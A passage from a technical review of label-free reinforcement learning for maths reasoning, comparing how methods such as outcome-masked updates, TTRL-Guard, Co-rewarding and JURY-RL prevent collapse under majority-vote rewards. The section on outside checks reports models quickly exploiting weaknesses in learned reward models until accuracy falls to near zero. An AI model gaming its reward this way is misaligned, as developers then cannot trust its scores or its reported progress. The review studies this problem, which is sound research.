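SCOPE did slightly better on Llama, and CoVerRL scored highest on AMC with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and on AIME 2024 with Qwen3-4B. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, much of TTRL-Guard's advantage over voting came from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 15.6% to 24.1%, a difference of two or three problems.

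On MATH-500, the share of problems on which Llama got clearly worse fell from 53.8% under voting to 24.0% under TTRL-Guard, while the share it newly learned to solve rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. This supports the idea that repeated updates on contested problems cause models to lose correct answers, but it does not show that protecting rare answers helps them win the vote. All the models were tested on the same benchmarks they had trained on, and the paper reports no pass@k, so the effects on unfamiliar problems and on the variety of answers are unknown.

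### Blocking updates through the answer

Ye and colleagues use an outcome-masked update to test whether collapse comes from a push towards one answer on every problem. The update excludes the tokens inside the answer box from the gradient, so it directly changes only the reasoning and the formatting.

The main comparison with voting also changed the reward, but the ablations isolate the effect of the mask, and removing it from the full method brought the collapse back. The results with partial masks are consistent with this. Training stayed stable when answer tokens kept a quarter of their usual reward gradient, declined gradually at half, and collapsed quickly at three-quarters. In ordinary voting runs, the model's predictions for answer tokens also diverged from the starting model's much faster than its predictions for reasoning tokens did.

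Training can still reinforce an answer stated outside the masked span, such as when a chain of thought ends with "so the answer is 1" just before the box. Ye and colleagues did not see the chains converge in this way during ten passes through 7,500 MATH problems. They also trained Qwen3-14B-Base for ten passes, and its accuracy fell from a peak of 79.8% to 75.1% by the end under voting, but only from 80.6% to 80.3% with the mask.

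The full method also improves the vote. For every ordered pair of the eight samples, the model is given both solutions and writes only a short final answer, which adds 56 votes to the original eight. Drawing 64 complete samples instead gives the same number of votes but did not help. It averaged 34.4% over nine tests, compared with 34.7% for 16 samples. This suggests that the wrong votes came mainly from the model's bias toward certain answers, not from chance in sampling.

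The mask did not stop the narrowing, however. These are the shares of AMC problems solved at least once in eight attempts after test-time training on them:

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Outcome-masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 56.6% | 49.4% | 57.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 49.4% | 31.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.9% | 55.4% | 57.8% |

The mask reduced the drop, but two of the three models still ended below their starting point. We would expect this if collapse across problems and narrowing within each problem have partly separate causes. The mask blocks a shared shortcut, but the vote still favours chains that lead to the popular answer.

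Ding tried to counter the shared push itself, in the model with two possible answers. The training adds a bonus βH($\bar p$), where $\bar p$ is the average probability of + across a batch and

$$H(\bar p)=-\bar p\ln\bar p-(1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)$$

This is highest when $\bar p$ is one half, so it does not push a balanced batch in either direction, but it resists a shift of all problems towards +. In the solvable model, any β above ½ stops the shift from growing and preserves accuracy.

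In the small Transformer, accuracy fell to chance despite the bonus. Ding attributes this to the network having other ways to shift its answers to many problems at once while keeping the numbers of + and − equal. When the bonus suppresses the push towards a single answer, the strongest of these other patterns takes over. The bonus would also suit competition mathematics poorly if some answers are more common than others. Ding did not test it on a pretrained language model.

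### Asking the question a second way

*Co-rewarding* tries to make a model's agreement with itself harder to game by asking each question in two wordings. The majority answer to one wording becomes the pseudo-label for the other. If the majority answer is 12 for the original and 15 for the reworded version, samples that answer 15 to the original are rewarded. This reduces the reward for habits triggered by particular wording.

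The method still needs no ground-truth labels, but a person or another model has to write the rewordings. If a rewording changes the correct answer, both versions of the question get wrong labels. The method cannot correct a mistake that the model makes under both wordings. It also does not rule out collapse in principle, since a model that answers 1 to every question gives the same answer under any wording.

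Tests by other researchers support these doubts. In Ye and colleagues' ten-pass runs, the method's output became increasingly uncertain (high-entropy). When Zhou and colleagues used the method to train Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500, pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 10.0% to 13.6%, but pass@16 fell from 32.4% to 25.9%. Both groups tested the method as a competitor to their own, and Zhou and colleagues note that they did not tune each method separately.

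A second version of Co-rewarding takes its pseudo-labels from a slowly updated copy of the model. Fixing the labels before training, as Shafayat and colleagues proposed, removes the feedback completely, so the labels cannot drift, but it also preserves every mistake the starting model made. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, fixed labels raised the average only from 42.2% to 43.1% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 30.6% to 32.8% for OctoThinker.

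### Adding an outside check

A reliable checker that the model cannot influence should break the feedback loop. But a learned checker can have weaknesses of its own, which the model quickly learns to exploit during training. Ye and colleagues tried three existing reward models, which are networks trained to score the steps of a solution. With each of them, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the validation problems fell from about 53% to between 0% and 2% within 30 to 40 training steps.

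JURY-RL takes the majority answer and tries to prove it correct in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. Samples with that answer earn the reward only if the proof succeeds. If the attempt is inconclusive, they get no credit, and the method spreads a reward with an average of zero over the other answers. Chen and colleagues report pass@1 close to that of ground-truth training, with higher pass@k and more varied responses. This fits the finding in *When Self-Belief Misleads* that training became stable once the researchers left out wrong labels.

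JURY-RL needs no answer key, but it is not label-free in the sense used here, because part of the reward comes from outside the model's own samples. It also depends on translating each problem and answer into Lean. If the translation is wrong, Lean can accept a valid proof of a different statement. An unproved answer may be wrong or just too hard to prove, so the check is weakest on hard problems, where the votes are least reliable.

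He and colleagues tested self-verification on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, one solution is 3 × 5 + 7. A model may be better at checking solutions than at finding them, because checking takes only arithmetic while finding one requires search.

The paper mentions both the model's own verdict and a ground-truth scoring function. The training was label-free if the verdict set the reward and the function only measured accuracy. Otherwise, if the function set the reward, it was ordinary reinforcement learning with an automatic checker. Neither version needs an answer key, because the target is part of the puzzle. He et al. describe the evidence for such checks as preliminary, and most mathematics problems lack such a simple test.

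### Stopping early and choosing the problems

Early stopping can keep much of the benefit of training, though it does not remove any cause of collapse. At the best checkpoints in Ye and colleagues' comparison, majority voting achieved 75% to 83% of the average gain from the answer key, depending on the model. Average pass@k on five mathematics tests was also above the starting level for both Qwen models, but it fell from 46.3% to 42.2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Much of the loss of variety in longer runs may therefore happen after accuracy has peaked.

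However, finding these checkpoints took a validation set of 5,000 labelled problems. A developer with that many answers could train on them, though a few hundred would be enough to detect a large fall in accuracy.

Training on few problems needs no labels and prevented collapse in He and colleagues' experiments. But, as earlier sections showed, it does not preserve variety, and it fails when almost every vote is wrong.

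Ordering problems from easy to hard is meant to keep the votes reliable while the model improves. Difficulty can be measured by human ratings or, without labels, by how often the starting model's samples agree, though the second method rates a problem as easy when the samples agree on a wrong answer. Roy and colleagues trained on problems in easy-to-hard order, ignored samples from problems with no majority, and reported gains even for small models. Ding also recommends starting with problems on which the model is confident, so that fewer undecided problems amplify the shared push, but has not tested this.

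Leaving out hard problems seems to help less. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 42.8% when trained only on problems with high agreement, barely above the 42.2% from voting on all problems. RESTRAIN averaged 41.7% when it ignored low-agreement problems instead of penalising their samples. Bad votes on the hardest problems are therefore unlikely to be the whole cause of the brittleness. Filtering by agreement still keeps wrong answers that many samples share.

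### Cost, harder problems and length of training

The main methods differ in what they need and in how long researchers have tested them:

| Method | Extra requirement | Cost compared with voting | Reported run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVOL-RL | Embedding model | About 100 seconds more per step | 180 steps on MATH-500, no collapse |
| TTRL-Guard | Vote history for each problem | 4% more time per step (Llama) to 29% less (Qwen2.5-7B) | 30 passes over MATH-500, some problems still got worse |
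| RESTRAIN | One round of votes before training | About the same | About 1,600 steps on DAPO, no collapse |
| Outcome-masked updates | None | 57% more time per step, mostly for the paired comparisons | Ten passes over MATH, no collapse |

Co-rewarding needs samples for both wordings of each question, and JURY-RL needs a proof attempt for each proposed answer. TTRL-Guard can save time by skipping some updates. The mask adds almost no computation, so a developer worried only about collapse could use it without the paired comparisons.

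The methods' gains over voting are not directly comparable, because the models, problems and lengths of training differ. In Yu and colleagues' setup, voting collapsed after about 50 steps, so almost any stable method would look much better by the end. The papers on EVOL-RL and outcome masking do not test the two methods together, although EVOL-RL mainly addresses variety and outcome masking mainly addresses collapse.

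On harder and newer exams, most of these methods still do worse than training with the answer key. Qwen2.5-7B scored 14.2% on AIME 2024 when trained with outcome masking, compared with 11.3% with voting and 18.3% with the answer key. On three exams released after Qwen2.5-7B, the model trained with outcome masking solved an average of 18.2% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 6.5% with voting and 15.2% with the answer key. These exams have only 93 problems in total, so the lead over the answer key is about three problems.

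EVOL-RL also helped in other subjects. After training on MATH with EVOL-RL, Qwen3-8B-Base had a pass@4 of 78.5% on the many-subject test MMLU-Pro, compared with 74.5% before training and 73.9% after training with voting. But on BBEH, a set of difficult general reasoning tasks, its pass@1 was slightly lower than with voting (11.5% compared with 12.1%).

A training run that looks stable may still collapse later. One version of RESTRAIN, without the fixed problem weights, improved quickly and held its accuracy for about 1,500 steps before dropping sharply. EVOL-RL ran for 180 steps on MATH-500 with eight problems per step, or about three passes through the set, which is too short to show whether it prevents a late collapse.
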